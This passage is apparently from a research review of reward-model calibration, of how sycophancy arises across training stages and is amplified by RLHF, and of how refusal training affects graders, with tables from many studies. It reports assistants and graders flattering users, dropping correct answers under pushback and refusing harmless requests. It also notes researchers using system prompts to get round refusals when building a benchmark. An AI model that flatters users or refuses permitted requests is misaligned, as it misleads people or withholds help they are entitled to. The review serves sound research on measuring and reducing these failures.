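A generative judge is exposed to all of these effects, because its verdict is a token and its confidence is often the probability of that token. Anthropic used such a judge in place of human raters to assess harmlessness in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The researchers showed a "feedback model" a conversation, two answers, and one of 16 principles, chosen at random, for picking the less harmful answer. They then trained a preference model using the feedback model's probabilities for "(A)" and "(B)" as targets.

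For the main version, they used a pretrained model and expected its probabilities to be fairly well calibrated because the task was multiple choice. They found that the probabilities were "reasonably well-calibrated" on their test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Training the preference model on these probabilities gave much better results than training it on probabilities rounded to 0 or 1.

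In another version, the feedback model reasoned before it chose. Anthropic used an assistant trained with RLHF to be helpful, since it wrote better reasoning. The reasoning typically stated which answer was better, so the probability the model gave each answer was close to 0% or 100%. Limiting the probabilities to between 20% and 80% improved the results slightly, and a limit of 40% to 60% improved them further. Without a limit, the assistant trained on this feedback learned to give more extreme responses.

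The tighter limit discards almost everything in each verdict except which answer the grader preferred. To match a target of 99%, the preference model must produce a score gap of 4.6, but to match a target of 60% it needs a gap of only 0.4. Anthropic got better results this way, which suggests that the original probabilities contained little useful information about how much better one answer was. This is weak evidence about tuning, though, because Anthropic changed the model and added reasoning at the same time, attributed the extreme probabilities to the reasoning, and judged the effects of the limits qualitatively.

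Base models have some ability to grade before any assistant tuning. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Base a few examples and had it answer requests and predict the scores GPT-5.4 would give its answers. The scores ran from 0 to 9 for each of five qualities, including helpfulness and correctness. Their calibration measure is based on the average difference between predicted and actual scores, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. This measure is not ECE, so the figures below cannot be compared with those above.

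| Benchmark | Base model | After ordinary reinforcement learning | After the team's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.702 | 0.716 | 0.746 |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 | 0.517 | 0.547 | 0.609 |
| WildBench v2 | 0.504 | 0.541 | 0.609 |

Their method alternates reinforcement learning with supervised training on GPT-5.4's actual scores. The supervised step changes only how the model predicts scores, not its answers. The method needed about 160 different examples, while the ordinary reinforcement learning in the comparison needed about 31 times as many. The team concludes that pretraining had already supplied most of the ability and that later training brought it out. But before this later training, the base model's predictions were noisy and often overconfident. The experiment started with base models, so it cannot show whether a tuned assistant would have predicted the scores better.

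*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) started with two judges that had already been instruction-tuned, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and tested them on 1,000 pairs of answers. Gemini-2.5-Flash had judged each pair ten times, playing randomly chosen personas so that its verdicts would vary. The judges had to predict the share of those verdicts that favoured each answer. The team then retrained the judges by reinforcement learning on 50,000 pairs with one verdict each, using a reward of 1 minus the squared error of the stated probability. In the table, agreement is the share of pairs on which the judge chose the same answer as the majority of Gemini's verdicts.

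| Source of the probability | Gemma ECE | Gemma agreement | Qwen ECE | Qwen agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict token | 0.129 | 80.7% | 0.210 | 73.8% |
| Stated in words | 0.118 | 77.7% | 0.185 | 67.2% |
| Verdict token, temperature adjusted | 0.083 | 80.7% | 0.153 | 74.0% |
| Stated in words, after retraining | 0.088 | 87.1% | 0.102 | 85.8% |

Adjusting the temperature, a single parameter, removed only 36% of Gemma's ECE and 27% of Qwen's. Retraining halved Qwen's ECE and raised its agreement by 12 points over the verdict token. For Gemma, retraining gave slightly higher ECE than adjusting the temperature did, but much better agreement. The retrained judges learned to match the spread of one model's verdicts, which could be quite different from the spread among real raters. Both judges started from tuned models, so the experiment shows that retraining can improve calibration after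 tuning, but not how much of the original error came from the tuning.

In these tests, asking for a probability in words was only slightly better than reading the verdict token. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) had earlier found that stated confidence, combined with a temperature adjustment, often cut ECE by more than half for ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 2. But in the 2026 tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, all six assistants were worse calibrated when they stated a percentage than when the team read the probability of the token "true".

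A model's confidence in an answer also depends on where the answer appears in the conversation. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same MMLU answers in either the assistant's turn or the user's turn. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher in the assistant's turn, depending on how they asked for it. Deference to the user would produce the opposite result. A generative judge normally reads both of the answers it compares in the user's message, so it avoids much of this effect. A scalar reward model usually reads each answer in the assistant's turn, but if this raised both scores equally, the difference between them would not change.

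### Why reward training can repair calibration

Consider a grader that gives its choice a 99% probability on every pair and is right 75% of the time. Its average logarithmic loss is

−0.75 ln 0.99 − 0.25 ln 0.01 = 1.16

If it gave 75% on every pair, the loss would be

−0.75 ln 0.75 − 0.25 ln 0.25 = 0.56

A grader that always gives 50% would have a log loss of 0.69, so the overconfident grader does worse, even though it ranks most pairs correctly.

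Bradley–Terry training uses this loss, so it pushes an overconfident grader's scores closer together. When the grader is 99% confident, each correct ranking widens the score gap with a gradient of 0.01, and each wrong one narrows it with a gradient of 0.99. With three correct rankings for every wrong one, the total narrowing gradient is 33 times the widening one. The two balance when confidence falls to 75%, which reduces the score gap from 4.6 to 1.1. The model can make this change just by shrinking the weights in its reward head. Every comparison provides information about the overall scale, so even a modest dataset should be enough to correct it.

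The reward head also starts untrained, and it replaces the output layer that produced the assistant's overconfident answers. So poor calibration on multiple-choice questions is not evidence that a reward model built from the same checkpoint will be poorly calibrated. This reasoning applies to models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. Regression models like those in the main experiment by Ahrabian and colleagues predict ratings instead, and converting the difference between two ratings into a probability of preference requires fitting a formula.

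Bradley–Terry training can produce well-calibrated preference models. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant*, Bai and colleagues plotted their preference models' accuracy against the score gap and compared the result with the Bradley–Terry curve. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated, and those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly underconfident. However, these models had not been instruction-tuned, so they had little overconfidence from earlier tuning for Bradley–Terry training to correct.

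Xiao and colleagues improved the calibration of several preference-tuned assistants, including a DPO-tuned Tülu version of Llama 3.1 8B, by fine-tuning them on multiple-choice questions with known answers. ECE fell from between 14% and 20% to between 2% and 7%. They argue that above a certain level of accuracy, a model can't become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy, so further training forces a trade-off between the two. Similarly, a second pass through the comparisons could conceivably improve a reward model's rankings while making its probabilities too extreme.

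*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) reports a similar recovery in process reward models, which score the steps of a solution and estimate the chance that it will end in a correct answer. Before correction, they overestimated that chance, especially for weaker models and harder problems. A process reward model from the Qwen family was poorly calibrated at first, but after fine-tuning it was better calibrated than two others, Shepherd and ReasonEval, so initial calibration didn't predict final calibration well in this case.

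### What retraining cannot restore

Shrinking the scores corrects their scale but cannot restore a distinction that the backbone no longer represents. Suppose raters prefer the more detailed answer 95% of the time in one group of comparisons, where the detail is accurate, and 55% of the time in another group of equal size, where it is mostly padding. If the hidden representations separate the two groups, a reward head can learn to predict 95% for one and 55% for the other. If tuning has erased that separation, the best it can do is predict 75% for both.

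Both graders choose the detailed answer every time, are right on 75% of the pairs, and have an ECE of zero. But the average logarithmic loss is 0.44 for the grader that can tell the groups apart and 0.56 for the one that cannot, so a study that reported only accuracy and ECE would miss the damage.

Reward training may restore a lost distinction, but only if the comparisons contain enough examples of it. If SFT makes features more alike, as Huang and colleagues propose, it would cause this kind of loss. The temperature correction by Kadavath and colleagues suggests a milder problem, in which the scale is wrong but the underlying information survives. That evidence is inconclusive, because a temperature adjustment can lower ECE even when some distinctions have disappeared.

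Blending a tuned model's weights with those of its base model might preserve more of the original information. Hu and colleagues tried this with several models. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, a blend of 70% tuned and 30% base Llama 3.1 8B had an expected calibration error of 0.065, compared with 0.320 for the tuned model. It also answered 33.0% of the questions correctly, more than the base model (31.5%) or the tuned model (29.1%). The team tested these blends on answering questions, not as starting checkpoints for reward models, but a developer with both sets of weights could try one with little extra work.

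### Calibration measured in finished reward models

*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) measured the calibration of the Bradley–Terry-trained reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. It converted the scores of the four answers to each question into the probability that each was the best, using the Bradley–Terry formula extended to more than two options. It left out the Ties domain, where several answers can be right. Models with lower expected calibration error (ECE) tended to rank higher on the benchmark. This relationship was strongest in Focus and Safety and weakest in Math and Precise Instruction Following.

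Such a test cannot fully show whether a reward model's probabilities match people's preferences, because each question has one correct answer, while raters often disagree. A reward model that learned to give modest probabilities because its raters were divided could look underconfident on questions with clear answers. Pooling all four answers also makes the errors look smaller, as it did in the MMLU tests.

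*InfAlign* (2024) reported a less favourable result for a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, but it used "calibrated" in another sense. There, an answer's score is calibrated if it shows what share of the other answers to the same prompt that answer beats. The paper compared scores with ranks for 100 answers to each of ten prompts, and the model failed on most prompts. A reward model can fail this test and still predict preferences well, because 100 nearly equal answers should get nearly equal scores even though their ranks run from first to last.

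Neither study groups its results by starting checkpoint, and no published study appears to. A team could start reward models from a base model and from each stage of its tuning, train them all on the same comparisons, and test them on new pairs that several people had judged. This would not need a new benchmark, since ECE requires only a probability for each comparison and a record of which answer was better. The team would need to report logarithmic loss as well as ECE, before and after adjusting each grader's temperature. If the differences disappeared after the adjustment, the earlier tuning would have affected only the scale of the scores. If one checkpoint still had a higher loss at the same accuracy, its grader would be worse at telling clear preferences from close ones.

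## Whether reward models inherit sycophancy

Overconfidence mostly affects the scale of a reward model's scores, so training on almost any set of comparisons can correct it. Sycophancy changes which answer scores higher, so reward training can correct it only with comparisons in which an accurate answer is preferred to an agreeable one.

A reward model could come to favour sycophantic answers in two ways. Raters may prefer answers that agree with the user, and the reward model learns that preference from their labels. Or the starting checkpoint may already lean towards agreement, and some of that tendency survives reward training. Only the second would count as harm from earlier tuning. Better comparisons would fix the first problem, while a different starting checkpoint might fix the second. Most studies test only the effect of the labels, or measure sycophancy in assistants instead of reward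 models.

### Early findings

Researchers have disagreed about where sycophancy comes from since they first measured it, as *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) recounts. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither added to this nor removed it. In 2023, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist repeated one of their tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. Only OpenAI's later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user. The same year, Wei and colleagues found sycophancy in base versions of Google's PaLM with at least 62 billion parameters, and found that instruction tuning increased it.

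*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that human raters and preference models both often chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Raters were also more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. This made biased preference labels the standard explanation for sycophancy. But a preference model trained on such labels would favour agreement whatever checkpoint it started from, so the result doesn't rule out that the checkpoint also contributes.

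### How much the labels reward agreement

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, directly examined the labels in three sets of human comparisons. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness, Chatbot Arena collects votes from users of a public website, and Community Alignment comes from annotators in five countries. A language model rated each answer on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly endorsing it.

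| Dataset | Comparisons | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 18,060 | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 12,759 | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 32,891 | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

When the two answers in an HH-RLHF pair differed in agreeableness, annotators preferred the more agreeable one 59% of the time. If nothing else distinguished the answers, Bradley–Terry training would give the more agreeable one a score advantage of ln(35.5/24.9), or about 0.35. The advantage would be about the same for Chatbot Arena and only 0.10 for Community Alignment.

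Much of this agreement is deserved, because users are often right. For valid factual claims, the preferred answer was more agreeable by about 14 percentage points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. For invalid claims about morality or personal relationships, which are more worrying, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Two reward models built from the same checkpoint could therefore differ in sycophancy just because their developers chose different comparisons. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that a dataset full of valid claims could still teach a model a general link between agreement and reward.

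For a generative judge, grading instructions can have the same effect as biased labels. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, such as empathy and social harmony, that were likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. They trained Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning, using grading instructions that either emphasised or suppressed these values. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher with the instructions that emphasised them. Randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

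### When optimisation amplifies the bias

A small bias in a grader's scores can produce a much larger bias in the assistant trained on those scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved when this happens. They assume that RLHF reaches its best solution, which multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

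Take a request that contains a false claim, and let p be the probability that the starting assistant endorses it. Let m₁ be the average of e^(r/β) over the assistant's endorsing answers and m₀ the average over all its other answers. After training, the probability of endorsement is

p·m₁ / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

Subtracting p gives the change:

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

The denominator is always positive, so sycophancy increases exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀, meaning that endorsing answers are overrepresented among those with high rewards. Suppose the assistant initially endorses the claim 20% of the time, and endorsing answers always score one point more than the others. The rate rises to 40% if β is 1 and to 65% if β is 0.5. If the initial rate is 1%, it rises only to 2.7% when β is 1, because there are few endorsing answers to amplify. The assistant's earlier tuning therefore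 affects the outcome even if it has no effect on the grader.

When optimisation is weak, comparing the average rewards of the two groups is enough to tell whether sycophancy will rise or fall. Strong optimisation gives more weight to rare answers with very high scores, which can reverse the result. Suppose endorsing answers always score 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and the other 1% score 10. Under weaker optimisation, with β at 5, m₁ is 1.22 and m₀ is 1.06, so sycophancy rises. Under stronger optimisation, with β at 1, m₁ is 2.7 and m₀ is 221, so sycophancy falls. Shapira and colleagues proved a similar result for best-of-N selection, in which a developer samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

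They also connect the rewards to the labels. If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, the average reward gap equals the average log-odds that a rater prefers an endorsing answer to a correction. This average can be negative even when endorsing answers win most comparisons. Suppose nine-tenths of endorsing answers beat any correction 60% of the time, and the remaining tenth win only 1% of the time. Endorsing answers then win 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds is −0.09, so the reward model favours corrections on average.

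This part of the argument assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can represent any set of scores. Under those conditions the starting checkpoint has no influence, so the theorem covers only sycophancy that comes from the labels. Shapira and colleagues extend it to reward models that fit the raters imperfectly by allowing for the average error. A leaning inherited from the checkpoint would be part of that error, but the theorem doesn't separate it from other causes.

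### Reward tilt in finished graders

Shapira and colleagues then tested whether real reward models favour agreement with false claims. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. They scored all the answers with three public reward models, which had between 0.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each reward model gave the endorsing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

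So these graders favoured correction on most prompts, but agreement on a large minority. Under best-of-N selection, choosing from more answers made the selected answer more likely to be sycophantic on prompts where the grader favoured agreement, and less likely on the others.

Some of the tilt towards agreement may reflect style. The team told the model to support the user when writing one group of answers and to put accuracy first when writing the other. A reward model that gives higher scores to an encouraging tone, or lower scores to hedging, would appear to favour agreement. The team also didn't vary the starting checkpoint, so the tilt could have come by either route.

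A grader can favor agreement even if it wasn't built from a sycophantic assistant. One of the three graders was built on DeBERTa, an older kind of model that reads text but does not write answers, so it had never been an assistant. It favored agreement about as often as the other two.

### Sycophancy in assistants, stage by stage

Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints of OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from base models to finished assistants. Each model answered multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence suggesting one of the options, such as "I think the answer is B". The team varied who made the suggestion and how confidently.

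Previous studies had mostly counted how often a model changed its answer, which depends on both how strongly the suggestion influences the model and how confident the model was originally. Yao and colleagues measured these separately. They define the "gap" as the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the model's own answer and that of the suggested one, and the "push" as the amount by which the suggestion reduces the gap. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 80% and a wrong one 5%, and these become 50% and 25% after the user suggests the wrong one. The gap falls from 2.8 to 0.7, a push of 2.1, but the model keeps its answer. The same push would have changed the answer of a model that started with 60% and 20%, because its gap was only 1.1.

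By this measure, deference to a claim in the prompt comes from pretraining. A professor's suggestion pushed every base model further than one from a stranger described as unreliable. The team made ten such comparisons in each lineage on each of four datasets, and the direction was the same before and after tuning in 196 of 200 cases. Tuning increased the margin by which models favored their own answers by a factor of about two to twenty. Finished assistants therefore often changed their answers less than base models did, even though the suggestions pushed them just as hard.

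The results were different for giving way in conversation, which the team tested by replying "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" after the model had answered. The three base models that could be tested mostly kept their correct answers, abandoning at most 20% in nearly every confidence group. Finished assistants abandoned more than half of their least confident correct answers and between 6% and 52% of their most confident ones. This behaviour was already present after SFT. In Tülu 3 it was strongest at that stage and DPO reduced it, while in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage.

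*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy in three model families over the course of training. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question after a rebuttal. The Perez test measures how often a model agrees with the user's stated opinion, with 50% as the neutral point. ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy in personal advice, such as validating the user or avoiding direct guidance. All scores are percentages, and higher scores mean more sycophancy.

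| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
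| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that most of the sycophancy comes from pretraining and SFT. Preference tuning raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The largest increase after SFT came from OLMo 3's RLVR stage, which added 11.7 points on the Perez test.

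SmolLM3 also has a checkpoint from mid-training, a stage between pretraining and SFT that used reasoning examples. The model's SycEval score fell from 65.9 to 24.5 during mid-training, then rose to 53.4 after SFT. On the Perez test, the whole increase came during mid-training, when the score rose from 71.4 to 96.1. A single stage can evidently reduce one kind of sycophancy while increasing another.

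The combined SycEval scores average over a similar split, this time between math and medical questions. After SFT, models in all three families abandoned correct mathematical answers less often than their base models did. For Tülu 3, the rate fell from 54.6% to 27.6%. On medical questions, the rate rose from 61.2% to 79.6% for Tülu 3 and from 66.1% to 86.0% for SmolLM3, and changed little for OLMo 3.

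The base models' high SycEval scores are compatible with Yao and colleagues' finding that base models mostly keep their answers, because every SycEval rebuttal names an alternative answer, some add invented evidence, and half come before the question instead of after the model's reply. When Yao and colleagues named an alternative in conversation, the Llama base model switched to it about half the time, close to its 59.0% on SycEval. In both studies, base models were susceptible to a specific wrong answer. Tuning seems to make models more likely to abandon their answers even when the user merely objects.

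### Base models that give no usable verdict

Comparisons with base models are less certain because many of their responses can't be scored. On ELEPHANT, only 15–48% of base model responses were coherent and addressed the user's situation. Discarding the rest raised base models' rate of validating advice seekers by 14 to 21 points. Without that filter, SFT would have appeared to add much more sycophancy than it did.

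The problem was worse when Yang and colleagues asked models for a one-word judgment on whether someone was at fault in a personal dispute. They used 2,000 cases in which an online community had blamed the person telling the story. OLMo 3's base model excused that person in 99.7% of cases, and SmolLM3's base model did so in 0.2%. Neither figure measures sycophancy, since each model gave one label almost every time, regardless of the case. SmolLM3's mid-training checkpoint never gave a usable verdict. Yao and colleagues had to leave the OLMo 2 base model out of their conversation test because it stopped answering with a letter.

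Part of the older disagreement may have the same cause. Yao and colleagues cite three other 2026 studies of base models and tuning. One found that small base models abandoned their answers about half the time when challenged, while another found that they rarely gave in. The third found that giving in increased mainly during preference tuning. The studies used different methods to prompt the base models and judge their answers.

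### From a sycophantic assistant to a sycophantic grader

Stage-by-stage studies measure sycophancy in what a model writes, but a reward model only scores what others have written. A model that writes more agreeable answers may not score agreement more highly, so neither study shows that a more sycophantic checkpoint produces a more sycophantic reward model.

As with refusals, a new reward head can learn to penalise agreement as easily as to reward it. A reward model could still plausibly inherit sycophancy if its training comparisons contain few false claims, since some differences in values persisted through reward training in Christian and colleagues' experiments.

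Deference to claims in the prompt seems more likely to carry over to a reward model than the habit of backing down. A reward model reads the user's claim before it reads the answer. If the claim makes the backbone treat a wrong answer as more likely to be correct, a head that has learned to reward accuracy will reward the wrong answer. The reward model would then favour agreement without having learned to prefer flattery. Starting from a base model would not avoid this, since Yao and colleagues found the deference in every base model they tested.

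*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) gives some support to this idea. It compares the attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) involved in sycophantic agreement in Llama-3.1-8B and its Instruct version. The two models shared seven of their ten strongest early heads and nine of their ten strongest late ones. The late heads had almost the same effect in both models, but the strongest early heads had more than twice the effect in the Instruct model. Converting either model into a reward model replaces the output layer but keeps all these heads. A developer who chose the base model would therefore start with a weaker version of the mechanism, though reward training could change it in either case.

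A generative judge is more likely to share the assistant's habits, but its instructions come from the developer, and the user with the mistaken opinion appears only in the conversation it is grading. A sycophantic judge might defer to a developer's hint about which answer should win and still notice that one of the answers flatters the user.

Despite its title, *Don't Blame The Preferences* does not rule out a bias toward agreement in the preference labels either. An assistant that already endorses claims 92% of the time can't get much worse. Under the amplification formula, if endorsing answers score one point higher and β is 1, its endorsement rate rises by only 5 percentage points, compared with 23 for an assistant that starts at 50%. Small increases during preference tuning are therefore compatible with a grader that clearly favours agreement, at least on the Perez test, where scores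 were already high after SFT.

Yang and colleagues' analysis of training data suggests that the labels are slightly biased toward sycophancy. They identified a direction in each model's activations that separates agreeing with the user from disagreeing. Adding it to the activations made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 much more sycophantic but had little effect on OLMo 3. In the preference data for all three model families, the chosen answers lay further along this direction than the rejected ones. But the measure is crude. For OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, the highest-scoring dataset consisted of grade-school math problems, which seldom contain a user opinion to agree with.

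### The experiment that would decide it

A team could settle the question by training reward models on the same comparisons from a base model and from each later stage of its tuning, with several runs per checkpoint. It would then score the same pair of answers, one endorsing a false claim and one correcting it, with and without the claim in the user's message. The quantity of interest is

[r(endorsing) − r(correcting)] with the claim − [r(endorsing) − r(correcting)] without it

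Using identical answers in both conditions would remove most of the style problem in Shapira and colleagues' test. Raw scores from different graders are not comparable, so the team would also need to report how often the claim reversed the ranking. Some claims should be true, so that a grader could not do well just by favouring disagreement.

Repeating the training with more comparisons about false claims would further help show whether sycophancy comes from the preference labels or the starting checkpoint. If reward models trained from different checkpoints became similarly sycophantic, the labels would have overridden the differences between checkpoints. If the reward model trained from the SFT checkpoint remained more sycophantic than the one trained from the base model, that would be evidence of inheritance. A stricter test would be to tune two copies of one base model identically, except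 that one also learns to flatter, and train a reward model from each.

No published study appears to have done this. The closest is *One Bias After Another* (2026), which measured how often five finished reward models favored a user's wrong answer on questions they otherwise judged correctly. The table gives this percentage for four sets of questions.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BigBench |
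|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 86.9 | 55.3 | 58.4 | 68.7 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 59.6 | 34.6 | 33.6 | 54.5 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 25.2 | 21.9 | 19.5 | 36.5 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 51.0 | 23.9 | 11.7 | 30.5 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 75.6 | 50.0 | 26.5 | 55.4 |

DeBERTa, the only model here not derived from an assistant, was sycophantic most often on every dataset. Its small size and older training data could explain this, since the larger of the two Qwen graders was also much less sycophantic than the smaller one. The two Llama graders have the same size and family, yet the Allen Institute's was sycophantic about 1.5 to 2.25 times as often as Skywork's. Their developers trained them on different comparisons, which suggests that the choice of comparisons matters a great deal, although the two may also have started from different stages of tuning. Of the two 8-billion-parameter Skywork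 graders, the Qwen version was much less sycophantic than the Llama version on GSM8K but more sycophantic on PlausibleQA and BigBench, so neither family was consistently better.

Removing a direction associated with agreement from the graders' representations had mixed results. It reduced the Allen Institute grader's rate on MMLU from 50.0% to 36.2% but raised it on GSM8K from 75.6% to 88.7%. Developers therefore can't count on a simple correction after training, so the choice of comparisons and checkpoint matters more.

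Malik and colleagues trained four reward models on the same 350,000 comparisons, one starting from the Llama base model and one from each of the three Tülu 3 stages. Running the test on these four models with and without a user's false claim would be a first version of the experiment needed to decide whether reward models inherit sycophancy, and it would require no new reward model training.

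## How refusal training affects judgments of refusals

Refusing a request is sometimes right, so how often a reward model prefers refusals doesn't show whether it grades well. Refusal training could improve a reward model by teaching the model it is built from to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. It could also make the reward model score refusals higher even when the request is harmless, and an assistant trained on those scores would then turn down harmless requests.

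In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured how often 21 open models refused harmless requests and how often they gave unsafe answers to harmful ones. The two rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). On one test, Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of the harmless requests and gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B refused only 0.8% and gave unsafe answers to 0.2%. Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.7% of the harmless requests and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of the harmful ones. A fair test of a grader therefore needs both harmless and harmful requests.

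### Safety scores by starting checkpoint

Both checkpoint comparisons described earlier include a Safety score. They used different benchmarks and training data, so only differences within a column are meaningful.

| Starting checkpoint | RewardBench Safety | RewardBench 2 Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 64.7 | 82.7 |
| Tülu 3 SFT | 84.9 | 89.8 |
| Tülu 3 DPO | 82.3 | 86.0 |
| Tülu 3 final | 83.5 | 86.4 |
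| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 84.6 | 89.6 |
| Hermes 3 | 83.8 | – |
| Qwen 2.5 7B base | – | 83.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | – | 79.8 |

On RewardBench, SFT raised Safety by 20.2 points, more than any other section and almost half of the overall gain. Ahrabian and colleagues think this is because tuning exposes a model to many safety examples. On RewardBench 2, SFT added 7.1 points for Llama, but the Qwen assistant scored 3.3 points below its base model.

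### What the harmless requests rule out

A bias toward refusals cannot by itself explain the RewardBench scores. A grader that always chose the refusal would score only about 66%, and every tuned checkpoint scored above 82%.

The totals also show that SFT made the grader better at choosing refusals for harmful requests but not for harmless ones. Let h be the share of the 490 harmful pairs that a grader gets right, and b the share of the 250 harmless pairs. Then h + b is 1 for a grader that chooses refusals at the same rate for both kinds of request, whatever that rate is, and 2 for a perfect grader.

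The grader from the SFT checkpoint got about 628 pairs right. Its h + b would be lowest if these were all 490 harmful pairs and 138 harmless ones, which gives 1.55. The grader from the base model got about 479 right. Its h + b would be highest if these were all 250 harmless pairs and 229 harmful ones, which gives 1.47. The SFT grader therefore had the higher h + b, whatever the actual split. The same calculation puts every other tuned checkpoint above the base model, though the DPO checkpoint only barely.

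Ahrabian and colleagues report only a combined score for harmful and harmless pairs, so it is unclear whether the SFT grader also rated refusals too highly. It could have judged every harmful pair correctly and only 55% of the harmless ones, or 77% of the harmful pairs and all of the harmless ones. The grader may also have relied more on clues in the answers, such as toxic wording, than on the request.

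RewardBench 2 has no such safeguard, because the refusal is the right choice in every Safety item. A grader could also sometimes find the refusal just by avoiding answers that read like a weak model's. Malik and colleagues found that most recent models refused these requests correctly, so they collected compliant answers from a wide range of models, including some with deliberately weak safety training, and used system prompts to get around other models' refusals.

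The higher RewardBench 2 scores after SFT could therefore mean that the reward model recognizes harm better, is more biased toward refusals, or detects poor writing better. The lower scores after DPO are just as ambiguous, because removing an excessive bias toward refusals would also lower the score.

### The preference data matters as much

The drop after DPO on RewardBench 2 also depends on which comparisons the reward models learned from.

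| Starting checkpoint | Tülu comparisons | Skywork comparisons | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 SFT | 81.1 | 88.0 | 89.8 |
| Tülu 3 DPO | 81.3 | 90.4 | 86.0 |
| Tülu 3 final | 81.8 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 86.7 | 92.0 | 89.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 78.4 | 83.6 | 79.8 |

With either source alone, the DPO and final checkpoints scored slightly higher than the SFT checkpoint. They fell behind only when Malik and colleagues combined the sources, by at most about 17 of 450 items. Replacing the Tülu comparisons with Skywork comparisons raised every checkpoint's score by 5 to 9 points, about as much as SFT added to the Llama base model.

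The low Qwen score might come from the assistant's tendency to refuse less often. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama assistants refuse more harmless requests than Qwen assistants do, and that these tendencies are fairly stable across generations. A grader built on a Qwen assistant might therefore give refusals lower scores, which would reduce its score on RewardBench 2.

The Qwen result is weak evidence that assistant tuning did harm, because the Safety score changed so much with a second pass of training. The Qwen assistant's grader scored 88.0 on Safety after one pass through the Tülu comparisons and 78.4 after two. That drop is almost three times the gap between the Qwen assistant and its base model. The second pass also raised the Ties score, which left the overall average slightly higher, so the version with the lower Safety score counted as the better one. Choosing the best run by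 its overall score can therefore hide large changes in how a grader treats refusals.

### How users rate different refusals

Benchmarks treat a refusal as right or wrong, but assistants can refuse in several ways. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people in the United States to rate a chatbot's answers to everyday questions with an ambiguous purpose, such as how to start a fire without matches. Each participant read an assigned motive before seeing the answer. For the fire question, the motive was either preparing for a camping trip or destroying evidence of a crime.

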